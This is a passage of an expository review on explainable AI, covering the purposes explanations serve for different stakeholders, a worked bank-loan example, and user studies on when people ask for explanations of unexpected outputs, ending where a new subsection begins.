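| Justifying a decision | it gives a sound reason for thinking the decision a good one |
| Finding faults | someone discovers an error in the model or its data |
| Improving the model | someone uses it to change the model, which then does better on a chosen measure |
| Learning from the model | someone learns a fact about the subject that holds outside the model |
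| Setting the right level of trust | people rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong |
| Contesting a decision | the affected person gains grounds for having it overturned |
| Changing the next decision | the affected person learns of a change they can make, and making it works |

Suppose the bank's developer discovers that the 70-point deduction is based on a few loans that happened to go unpaid. The deduction is then a fault, but removing it improves the model only if the new version predicts repayment better. If the developer instead finds that new customers who declare high incomes are often lying, the bank has learned something about its customers that would remain true even if it stopped using the model.

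Justification is easy to confuse with the other purposes. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research in the field aims to let people assess whether a decision is justified. Assessing a decision is different from defending it, because an honest assessment may find that the bank's decision was unjustified. Describing the process is not enough either. In an example from *Justifiability and AI*, a parent who asks why a child threw a rock at a window does not want to hear how the child's arm moved.

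### Stakeholders and their wants

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 publications and sorts the people concerned into five classes: developers, users, affected parties, deployers and regulators. A loan officer is a user, a loan applicant is an affected party, and the managers who decided to install the model are deployers. One person can belong to several classes.

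Langer and colleagues' table lists 29 things that different classes of people want from AI systems, such as fairness, usability and accountability. There is little evidence that explanations provide these things, and most of the publications in the table only assert that they do. For legal compliance, the table lists more than 30 publications but no empirical test. Langer and colleagues also used common sense to match many of the 29 things to a class of people when the publications didn't name one.

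They distinguish two ways of satisfying a want. A system satisfies the want for fairness *substantially* if it is fair, and *epistemically* if people can tell whether it is fair. Explanations mostly help with the epistemic side. An accurate explanation of B's refusal would reveal the deduction, but someone would still have to change the model to remove it.

A person's class is only a rough guide to the explanation they need. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) describes these needs as highly subjective and dependent on experience and context. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares two users of weather and climate models. A farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while an official setting water policy may need a view of the whole model.

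### Buchholz's means and ends

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turns these differences into a rule for choosing a method. Anyone who wants an explanation should first specify four things:

- the *topic*, or what to explain
- the *stakeholder*, or who receives the explanation
- the *goal*, or why they need it
- the *instrument*, or which method to use.

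The first three determine the fourth. People should use an instrument if and only if it furthers the goal they have specified, so they should start from the goal and work backwards. Knowing the stakeholder isn't enough to choose an instrument. A loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused the loan and how the model works internally, which are different topics that need different instruments.

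Buchholz applies the rule to counterfactual explanations and concludes that they are suited to contesting a decision but not to changing the next one, because they ignore causes outside the model. For example, the model would approve B at an income of 140. But if B reached 140 by moving to a job in another city, and missed a payment during the move, the score would be 50 + 70 − 10 − 70 = 40, and the bank would refuse again.

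This is a good objection to the advice about income but a weak one to the advice about the account. Once the account is a year old, B could miss six payments at the present income and still score 50. Whether a counterfactual is good advice therefore depends on what else is likely to change along with the feature it mentions, and how much margin the score has for those changes. The bank could check this for each counterfactual instead of ruling them all out.

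### Four people ask about B

The developer wants to know whether the deduction is a mistake. B's case shows where to look, but the answer depends on how many loans the deduction is based on and how many of the borrowers repaid.

The loan officer wants to know whether to follow the model's recommendation. The officer needs to know that the deduction is a precaution against false incomes to decide whether B's payslips make it unnecessary, but B's Shapley values do not give that reason.

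B wants to know whether the bank had the facts right, whether there are grounds for an appeal, and what to do next. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see automated decisions, wanted explanations for the same reasons. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." To check the facts, B needs to see the stored application. If B earned 210 and a clerk swapped the first two digits, the correct score would be 85 and B should have got the loan. A counterfactual calculated from the wrong income would not reveal the mistake. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds that people want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour.

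The regulator wants to know whether the deduction is unfair to some group and who is responsible for it. It cannot answer either question from B's refusal, so it needs approval rates by group and the bank's documents.

| Person | Scope | Access | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All customers with new accounts and high incomes | The model and its training data | Separate plots for old and new accounts, with repayment rates |
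| Loan officer | B's application | The model, and the bank's reason for the deduction | A rule with its justification |
| Applicant B | B's application | Queries, and the stored application | Two or three counterfactuals in plain words |
| Regulator | All applicants, divided into groups | Queries on many applications, loan records and documentation | Tables of approval rates, and a written history of the deduction |

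No single explanation would serve all four. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that any one explanation gives only a selective view of a model, so some newer systems offer several types and let people move between them.

### What users say they want

The needs described so far are mostly ones researchers expect people to have. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) asked 20 people about their needs as users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginner birders to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it.

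In a survey, 20 users of a bird identification app were curious about almost everything, from the training data to the reasons for a particular identification. But many would not have made much effort to find out, and one said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way." The exceptions mostly worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds. All 20 wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app. For instance, eight wanted it to show how confident it was, and others wanted to know which part of a recording contained the bird.

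The researchers then showed each participant three real identifications, two of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation. They had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up the explanations and told the participants they had. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give it better photos or recordings, and three, all with a strong background in AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers.

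Most participants preferred explanations that matched parts of the bird in their photo to parts of birds in other photos, because birders teach each other this way. Participants disagreed about heat maps. Many complained that the maps just highlighted the whole bird, and one asked, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

Participants formed these intentions during an hour-long interview about invented explanations, and nobody measured whether the explanations would have helped. Kim and colleagues also suspect that participants wanted to learn from Merlin because it is better at identifying birds than most of its users. People may not want to learn from a system that does something they can already do.

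Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, tested more directly whether the form of explanation people prefer depends on their purpose. They interviewed 32 people without technical training about four tasks: pricing a house, predicting diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam. For each purpose, participants picked one or more cards showing different kinds of explanation or background information. The table gives the number of times they picked each of four of these cards.

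| Purpose | Counterfactual | Rule | Feature attribution | Model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving one's own outcome | 18 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 11 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Setting the level of trust | 7 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 17 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Detecting bias | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Learning from the AI | 8 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The differences are large enough to support Buchholz's main point, even in a small sample. Counterfactuals were the clear favourite for improving an outcome but unpopular for judging whether to trust the model, where people more often wanted to know how well it performed. Performance figures don't explain any output, so some of what people want from explainable AI is simpler to provide than an explanation.

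In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) also found that healthcare workers consistently preferred explanations suited to their situation over technical transparency. Meske and colleagues distinguish the question "How did the AI decide?" from "Why does this make sense?" and propose that language models should answer the second.

### Where purposes conflict

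An explanation that makes sense to the user may not reflect how the model produced its output. Meske and colleagues describe a system that recommends a lower dose of a blood pressure drug, with feature attributions of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. In their friendlier version, the doctor reads that the patient's blood pressure has been good and that her kidney function has declined. This version leaves out age, which had the second-largest attribution, and presents blood pressure and kidney function as reasons for the same conclusion although their attributions have opposite signs. A doctor may well find it more useful for talking to the patient, but it would be a poor basis for checking the model because it could sound just as sensible if the model were wrong.

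Some Merlin users saw this danger. One warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, because they would be more likely to believe it. Later sections cover experiments on whether this happens. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations that did not suit their readers led to misplaced reliance, even though the underlying evidence was correct.

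The bank's managers have a reason to ignore the problem. According to Langer and colleagues, deployers want people to accept the system, and their worst case is users rejecting one that works properly. An explanation that made loan officers more willing to accept every output would please the managers, but it would make the officers worse at catching errors. The bank should therefore not judge explanations by how much they increase acceptance.

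Explanations that help applicants can also make the model less reliable. Langer and colleagues mention a personnel test that might become useless if candidates learned why they had scored badly, because they could then game it. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns which inputs the model favors may lie to supply them. This hardly matters with Merlin, since the user and the developers both want the bird identified correctly and a better photo helps them both.

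How serious this is depends on who supplies the feature. Telling applicants about the account's age is fairly safe because the bank records it, but telling them the income threshold is riskier if the bank takes their word for their income. Yet B needs that threshold to contest the refusal. The bank could reduce the conflict by checking incomes, or by showing the full rule to an independent reviewer who hears B's appeal.

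How much an explanation should contain also depends on its purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), one participant was willing to give up some faithfulness and completeness for an explanation that was easier to understand. But the study suggests that people who want to learn from a model need explanations that are stable, faithful and relatively complete. A one-line reason could satisfy B but mislead a developer who is looking for patterns.

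### The objection that explainability is no single goal

Because explanations serve so many purposes, some authors doubt that "explainability" is a useful goal. Buchholz discusses Krishnan's argument that explainability is only a means to ends such as safety and non-discrimination, and that talking about explainability hides those ends. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that "divergent and incompatible goals" have slowed the field. They distinguish explanations that serve human values from explanations used to question and validate models, and argue that researchers have neglected the second kind.

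Explanations are not always the best means, either. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) stresses that a model can have the properties people want without being explainable. The bank could find out whether it approves fewer recent immigrants by counting approvals, without any explanation.

The reply to Krishnan's point is that a field can have many goals as long as people say which one they mean. Buchholz accepts the point but makes the goal a separate part of the analysis. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining some aspect of a model from the ultimate aims the explanation serves.

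Researchers can then test explanations for each purpose separately. To test advice about the next decision, they can follow people who act on it and count how many succeed. For fault-finding, they can plant an error and see who notices. For learning, they can take the model away and test people on new cases. The same explanation may pass one test and fail another. For example, "wait until your account is a year old" would get B the loan, but it gives a developer no hint that the deduction might be a mistake. Readers can't tell from a claim that a method "improves explainability" which of these tests the method would pass.

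This reply seems right, although it doesn't cover every reason for explaining. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) distinguishes arguments that explanations improve outcomes from procedural arguments, which concern how a decision ought to be made. If fairness requires the bank to give B a reason, it must give one even if B never appeals or reapplies. An experiment can test whether B understood the reason, but it can't establish whether the bank had a duty to give it.

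## Why people ask about unusual outputs

People don't ask for explanations of most outputs. A common view in explainable AI is that they ask mainly when an output is unusual. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021) write in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* that the need for an explanation generally arises when a system's behaviour does not match the user's expectations. If so, designers could spare people a lot of reading by explaining only the outputs likely to surprise them. But "unusual" has several meanings, and surprise is not the only reason people ask for explanations.

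### Four meanings of "unusual"

A *rare* input or output has few others like it in the data. An *error* is a wrong output, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. An *expectation violation* is an output that differs from what a particular person expected. A *breach of a norm* is an output that violates a law, policy or moral standard.

Each of these can occur without the others. Suppose that the bank refuses one applicant in four, and consider three of its decisions.

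| Decision | Rare? | Error? | Unexpected? | Breach of a norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing B | The application is, but refusals are not | Only if B would have repaid | To B, yes; to an engineer who wrote the deduction as a fraud rule, no | Only if the deduction has no good reason behind it |
| Approving A, who then never repays | No | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing people who missed payments because their employers illegally withheld their wages | No | Not if they would have failed to repay | No | Arguably |

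B's refusal surprises B but not the engineer, so it makes no sense to call an output unexpected without saying who expected something else.

A's approval is a wrong output that looks ordinary. A has a modest income and one missed payment, and the bank approves many people like A. On the day of the decision, nobody had any reason to question the approval.

The third case is a common output that may be unjust. An applicant with an old account, an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 45, and the bank's staff would expect a refusal. The model may even predict correctly that such people often fail to repay. Someone would object only if they knew about the withheld wages and thought it unfair to count those missed payments.

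Rarity alone seldom prompts a question. Nearly every application has a unique combination of income, payment record and account age, and this surprises nobody. An error prompts a question only if someone suspects it. The claim that people ask mainly about unusual outputs is therefore most plausible for outputs that violate expectations. It may also hold for outputs that breach norms, because people can object to an output they fully expected.

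### Why a model refused, and why an alarm went off

An *anomaly detector* is software that finds unusual cases, such as failing machines or fraudulent payments. Explaining why it flagged a case is different from explaining an unusual decision. Suppose the bank runs a detector on incoming applications and it flags B. The bank has to explain the flag by saying how B differs from normal applicants, since few people with new accounts have such high incomes, but it has to explain the refusal by describing the 70-point deduction.

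The two explanations for B mention the same features, but a case can be unusual in just one of these ways. A new customer with an income of 150 and no missed payments is at least as rare as B, so the detector would probably flag them, but the model gives them a score of 55 and approves the loan. The model refuses the applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments, but the detector doesn't flag them.

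*Anomaly Explanation* (Yepmo, 2022) observes that most researchers have worked on explaining classifiers and paid less attention to anomaly detection. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) describes a technician who looks after thousands of networked devices, a few of which are probably faulty at any time. An anomaly score alone doesn't help the technician choose a repair.

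One anomaly detector scores each set of readings from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal). To explain a low score, the method picks the example nearest to the flagged case from those scoring close to 1. It uses that example as the baseline for integrated gradients, which estimates how much each reading contributed to the low score.

The explanation depends on which normal example is chosen, because there may be several kinds of normal. The bank's normal applicants might include long-standing customers with high incomes and new customers with modest ones. B's account age stands out compared with the first group, and B's income stands out compared with the second. Sipple and Youssef accept both answers as valid if the two examples are equally close and have the same score.

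They tested the method on faults in a ventilation device and an aircraft engine, for which expert technicians had marked the relevant readings. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the technicians' marks and each method's contributions. Their method had significantly lower errors than SHAP and LIME.

A correct explanation of a flag identifies what is unusual but not what caused it. A fraud officer who learns that B's income is unusually high for a new customer still has to find out whether B is lying, a clerk mistyped the figure, or B is well paid and has changed banks. The officer doesn't have to be surprised by a flag to want an explanation. Flags may arrive every day, and the officer asks about them because each one requires a decision.

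### The argument from effort

The case for expecting people to ask mainly about violated expectations can be set out in four steps.

1. Asking for an explanation, producing it and reading it all take effort.
2. If an output matches what a person expected, an explanation would teach them little.
3. If it doesn't match, either the output is wrong or the person has misunderstood something, and an explanation could show which.
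4. People ask when they expect to gain more than the effort costs, so their requests should cluster on violated expectations.

The first premise has good support. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. The medical profession therefore expects new doctors, but not experienced ones, to explain their decisions to senior colleagues. The effort required of the person asking also matters. Gregor and Benbasat conclude in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), a review of studies mainly on knowledge-based systems such as expert systems, that people will not use explanations that take "too much" effort to get.

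The second premise rests on the idea, which Miller traces to the psychologist Fritz Heider, that people look for explanations to build a stable understanding they can use for prediction and control. People who have just predicted an output correctly have little reason to revise their understanding.

However, people can predict a model's decision correctly for the wrong reasons. A loan officer who thinks the model ignores missed payments would give A a score of 70 and predict approval. The model gives A a score of 60 and approves the loan, so an officer who sees only the decision finds nothing unexpected. An explanation would teach the officer a lot, but the officer sees no reason to ask for one. So the second premise is true only of what people *think* they would learn. That is enough to predict when they will ask, but it does not show that they ask when they most need an explanation.

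B's case illustrates the third premise. B expected approval but was refused, so the bank may have the wrong data, the model may be faulty, or B may not know about the deduction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this kind of reasoning, called *abduction*, as starting from a surprising fact and looking for a hypothesis that would make it "a matter of course". Once B learns about the deduction, the refusal is no longer puzzling, even if B still thinks it unfair.

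If the argument is right, people should ask for fewer explanations as they get used to a system. Miller draws this conclusion and warns that a system that explains every decision without being asked may become increasingly distracting. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) suggests that a system need not repeat an explanation the user has learned unless something has changed.

The weakest part of the argument is step 4, which assumes that people sensibly weigh the effort against the gain. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people consider how useful an explanation would be, how it would make them feel and how it would affect their understanding, and that predictable biases distort all three judgements. For example, a person may not want to know why a model rates their risk of a disease as high, even if the rating greatly surprises them.

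### Abnormality in the psychology of explanation

Psychologists studied abnormality in explanations long before the current interest in explaining AI. In Hilton and Slugoski's *abnormal conditions model*, which draws on earlier observations by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, people explain an event by citing the conditions that were abnormal. Miller describes Hilton and Slugoski's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. The explosion required both the faulty seals and the oxygen in the atmosphere, but people find the seals a much better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

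The model mainly predicts which cause people will cite. It is also relevant to when they ask for explanations, because people who ask why *Challenger* exploded are implicitly comparing it with all the shuttles that didn't. Philosophers call the expected outcome in such a comparison the *foil*. If most shuttles exploded, people might instead ask why one had survived.

Miller calls abnormality both a trigger for requesting explanations and a criterion for choosing among causes. The experiments in his survey are mostly about choosing among causes. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They were more likely to wish that he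 had taken his normal route if they had read the first version, and that he had left at his usual time if they had read the second.

They did not simply pick the least probable event in the story, which is further evidence that abnormality is not the same as rarity. Their answers also depended on whose perspective they took. People whom Kahneman and Tversky asked to imagine being relatives of the truck's teenage driver more often mentally undid something the driver had done.

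Kahneman later developed these ideas with Dale Miller (not the Miller of the survey) into *norm theory*, published in 1986. According to this theory, an event itself brings alternatives to mind, and it seems abnormal if a different outcome is easy to imagine, even if people had not predicted anything beforehand.

This changes what counts as an expectation. B may have applied without thinking about the outcome, and thought of the reasons for approval only after reading the refusal. Another applicant, with an old account, one missed payment and an income of 19, scores 49.5 and gets an ordinary refusal, but if the bank tells them the score, they can easily imagine having earned slightly more. A researcher who only asked people for predictions beforehand would miss both kinds of surprise.

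Moral norms matter too. McCloy and Byrne gave people a story about a man who stopped several times on his way home. Participants were more likely to name a stop as a cause of what followed if it was inappropriate, such as a stop for a burger. If people treat improper behaviour as abnormal, they may ask about an unjust output even when it is common.

In his survey, Miller lists curiosity as a primary reason to ask for an explanation, alongside reasons other than surprise, such as a teacher's wish to test students. He also describes Malle's view that people ask to resolve contradictions in what they know or to manage their relations with others, for instance by changing someone's beliefs or actions. A customer who asks the bank "Why did you refuse me?" may be less interested in the model than in getting somebody to reconsider.

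### When someone owes an explanation

Whether people ask is a separate question from whether they are entitled to an answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, identify three conditions under which society considers a decision-maker obliged to explain:

- The decision affected someone other than the decision-maker. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an explanation, but a client whose money they lost may be entitled to one.
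- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, for example because the affected person could get compensation or the decision-maker could do better next time. A casino gains nothing from learning why a gambler placed a winning bet at roulette.
- There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

They give three grounds for the last condition. The *inputs* may be suspect because the decision-maker used something irrelevant or forbidden, or left out something necessary. Their examples include a surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon and a lender who refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. The *outcome* may be inexplicable, as when two apparently identical people get different decisions, or a self-driving car suddenly veers off an empty road. Or the *context* may give reason for distrust, even if the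 inputs and outcome look proper. For instance, company directors can be tempted to benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense.

B meets all three conditions. The refusal affects B, an appeal could reverse it, and the outcome is hard to reconcile with B's high income and clean payment record. If the bank also earned a commission for sending refused applicants to a more expensive lender, the context would be a second reason for suspicion.

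On the context ground, people may ask for an explanation even when the output doesn't surprise them. Shareholders, for example, may demand an explanation of a decision that looks normal because they know the directors had something to gain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe all three grounds as conflicts with how we expect the decision "will or should be made". This wording combines two of the four meanings of "unusual", since "will" refers to a prediction and "should" to a norm.

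They also treat the conditions as matters of degree. After a serious injury that someone could easily put right, people need less evidence of a mistake before they demand an explanation. If there are strong signs of a mistake, they may demand one for a minor harm.

US law broadly follows the same pattern. A person who complains usually has to present some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side must explain itself, which is difficult for someone affected by an unjust output that looks ordinary. The law makes some exceptions in areas such as employment and housing, where statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain.

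All this describes when people think an explanation is due. To find out when they actually want one, researchers have to study users.

### Studies of people using expert systems

In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) complain that since MYCIN, people had assumed expert systems needed explanations but had no theory of why users would consult them. They propose several factors to investigate, including the user's expertise and whether the user agrees with the system.

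Three years later, Gregor and Benbasat's review found that explanations matter to users when they perceive an anomaly, but also in two circumstances that don't involve anything unusual: when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem.

In *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, Mao and Benbasat (2000) analysed verbal protocols, which are records of what participants said while using an expert system for financial analysis in a laboratory experiment. Participants requested explanations when they had trouble understanding the output because something in it seemed anomalous to them. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in how they used them.

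This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because the participants were using a working system and the researchers could compare each request with what the person had been saying. But the study was exploratory and used only one type of system, in a laboratory. People learning a new program for an experiment may find more of its output puzzling than they would after a year of using it at work.

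Lim and Dey studied applications that react to their users' circumstances and, according to Miller, found that people commonly asked "Why not ...?" Someone who asks this has another outcome in mind, which fits the idea that people ask for explanations when their expectations aren't met. It doesn't prove the idea, because people can also ask out of curiosity about an outcome they never expected.

### Expected and unexpected outputs compared

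In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) compared how people respond to expected and unexpected outputs. They showed participants scenarios involving a program that classifies texts and asked what explanation they would prefer. One group chose from a list, while 55 other participants answered in their own words. Most participants wanted no explanation when the output matched expectations. They wanted explanations when it didn't, but disagreed about what kind.

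This result directly supports the second premise of the argument from effort. In *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (2024), Riveiro also lists some drawbacks of giving people explanations they don't need, including information overload and lost time. However, the participants were judging imaginary situations with nothing at stake, and a text classifier's output does not decide whether anyone gets a loan.

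*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) makes a similar comparison for robots. The 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, ranging from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do, and rated what the robot should say or do next, such as explain itself, apologise or ask for help. Explaining why it had acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot had behaved normally and successfully. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But a robot that fails at its task is both surprising and unhelpful, so the failure, rather than the surprise, could account for some of the difference.

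Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) measured surprise directly in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, using six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one typical description, a user asks the robot to clear cups from a table, and it first goes to open the dishwasher. The 33 participants rated their surprise from 1 ("not at all surprised") to 5 ("extremely surprised") and said whether they would like an explanation. Across 120 responses, each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

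Wang and colleagues interpret this as making people more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but odds are not the same as probabilities. Their formula is

odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^(surprise rating).

If the formula used the ratings as the numbers 1 to 5, the probability is about 42% at a rating of 1 (not at all surprised), 71% at 2, and 89% at 3. The probability rises steeply but doesn't triple with each point.

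Judging by the 42%, many people who were not surprised would still have liked an explanation. The estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the 0.22 runs from 0.07 to 0.70. The researchers designed every scene to be unexpected, so the study cannot show how people respond to a robot doing exactly what they predicted. Each person answered several questions, so the 120 responses are not independent, and the results may look more precise than they are.

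### Surprise or disappointment?

B's refusal is both unexpected and unwelcome, and either could be why B asks about it. An experiment by Yuan Sun and colleagues, published in 2026, helps separate the two. According to the news site TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?*, the researchers built a fake dating website and recruited 227 single adults in the United States to use it. The site told everyone that it normally produced five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. Participants could request more information about how it had produced their results.

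Those who got the promised five felt little need to know more. As Sun told Penn State, "If the system works fine, you just go along with it." Those who got only two wanted detailed explanations before they would trust the site. People who got ten also wanted to know why. Sun says the team had expected them to be satisfied with the good result, "but they weren't."

Surprise therefore seems to prompt questions even when the news is good, while bad news makes people want more detail. This is stronger evidence than most because the researchers created the expectation themselves and could vary the result in both directions. The evidence doesn't cover bad news that people expect. The applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments may have been almost certain of refusal and still ask what would have to change. Someone who isn't surprised by a decision could also ask either of the two questions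 that Mittelstadt and colleagues give for people subject to one: "Am I being treated fairly?" and "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?"

### Requests and stated preferences

Most of these studies asked people whether they would like an explanation, which is a poor guide to whether they would seek one. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt et al., 2025) describes two biases. People who are offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because there seems to be no downside, which an earlier study called the "why-not mentality". If they are instead asked an open question about what they would like explained, they have to imagine needs that they may never have had.

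In the kitchen study, 42% of unsurprised people would have accepted an explanation, some of them perhaps because of the why-not mentality. If so, stated preferences exaggerate demand most for ordinary outputs, which people have the least reason to ask about unprompted. Surprise could then have a larger effect than these studies suggest.

A few studies come closer to real behaviour. Mao and Benbasat's participants actually requested explanations, and the dating site gave its users the option to do so. In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues added an explainer to a program so that people could get explanations of any part of it at any time, and tracked which ones they requested. Participants had to stop and read an explanation, so they could take its drawbacks into account. But someone has to write all the explanations in advance, which is impractical for a large system.

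Another approach is to measure attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that how much attention people paid to an AI's explanations depended on how surprising the explanations were. The surprise came from the explanation itself, so people had to see it before they could decide that it was worth studying. If a system showed explanations only on request, these readers would miss them.

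People who are asked whether they want an explanation may say yes simply because they see no reason not to. Researchers can also reduce this effect by not mentioning explanations. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved problems with an AI that sometimes made moves for them, and the researchers asked what they had disliked about it. A common answer was that the reasons for its moves were hard to see. Only five participants stressed the need for explanations, but they raised the subject themselves. One said, "I couldn't understand its logic."

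### Other reasons to ask

Gregor and Benbasat's other two circumstances remain common reasons to ask. A trainee loan officer might ask about A's approval because it is typical, and typical cases help trainees learn the job. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, similarly suggest that people ask "Why rather than ...?" about unexpected events, but ask plain why-questions when they are curious about how something fits into the world.

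The need for a particular fact is especially common with everyday software. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people when they had needed an explanation in programs they had recently used. Some participants described their own mistakes, such as a formula that Excel would not accept. Earlier research that the study builds on found that people needed explanations about privacy, specialised terms and how to operate the interface, as well as unexpected behaviour. Many of these needs don't concern a model's output, so they don't directly contradict the claim that people ask about unusual outputs. But they show that a count of all requests for explanations would include many unrelated to unusual outputs.

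High stakes could prompt people to ask for explanations even when nothing looks wrong. A patient who has expected a recommendation for surgery for months might still want to know the reasons for it. But high stakes can also lead people to avoid explanations. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* describes how, in fields such as healthcare and finance, people need explanations to act but may fear what they will learn. None of the user experiments described above varied the stakes separately from surprise, so the size of their effect is unknown.

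Distrust is harder to separate from surprise because each can lead to the other. Shareholders who distrust a company's directors may ask about ordinary decisions. In the problem-solving study, one participant began to suspect, after seeing puzzling moves, that the AI "would choose incorrect moves on purpose".

Distrust can also stop people from asking. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), most participants said they would want to know why an AI had disagreed with them. But some who were confident in their own judgement would lose trust in the AI and not bother to check its explanation. The dating study suggests that self-blame can also stop people from asking. Sun notes that people who get an unexpected number of matches may think they have done something wrong, or that something is wrong with them. B might react the same way and never contact the bank.

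Harvard D3, a research institute, warns that outcomes can become less fair when people avoid explanations. It adds that teams may invest too little in explanations even when they would help experts combine their own knowledge with the AI's output. The lack of a request is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation would have been useless.

### Does "mainly" hold?

The claim that people ask mainly about unexpected outputs can mean either that a person is more likely to ask about an output if it is unexpected, or that most requests are about unexpected outputs. The evidence supports the first meaning, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because there are usually far more expected outputs than unexpected ones.

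Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them surprise users, and users ask for explanations of half of the surprising outputs and 1% of the others.

| | Outputs | Share that prompts a request | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Expected | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |

Users are 50 times as likely to ask about a surprising output as an expected one, yet two thirds of the requests are about expected outputs. If users asked about only 0.1% of expected outputs, there would be about 10 such requests, and five sixths of all requests would be about surprising outputs. Whether most requests come from surprise therefore depends on small differences in how often people ask about ordinary outputs, and the why-not mentality makes that rate the hardest to measure. To settle the question, researchers would have to record requests in everyday use and whether the user had expected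 each output.

Which outputs people ask about probably depends on the user. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) claims that people ask mainly about unusual outputs, but limits the claim to people without technical training who use systems they generally trust, such as household robots. Part of its support is second-hand, because it cites work by Liao and colleagues, who surveyed AI practitioners about the questions that users ask. The claim is plausible for these users, who have little reason to study a robot that does what they want. It is less plausible for trainees, auditors and fraud officers, whose work requires them to ask about ordinary cases.

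Wang and colleagues have turned the claim into a procedure for deciding when a robot should explain itself. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. For example, the robot explains why it opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups the first time it does so, but not after that. Different users can have different lists, because an action may surprise one person and not another.

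This is a sensible way to avoid annoying people in a kitchen. A bank that used the same procedure would explain only the first refusal like B's to a loan officer, even if the deduction was a mistake. It would not explain A's approval once similar approvals had become familiar, although A was the one who never repaid.

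## What an explanation of an unusual output should contain

B expected approval, so "Why did you refuse me?" means "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" Philosophers write the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. A *contrastive explanation* is an explanation of why P occurred rather than Q.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells a story that the philosopher Garfinkel used to show how much the foil matters. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber at all.

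A foil can also make an explanation shorter. A program that labels a picture "crow" could justify the label by listing the bird's beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows the picture shows a bird and needs only the differences, such as the magpie's white colouring.

### The factor that separates the case from its foil

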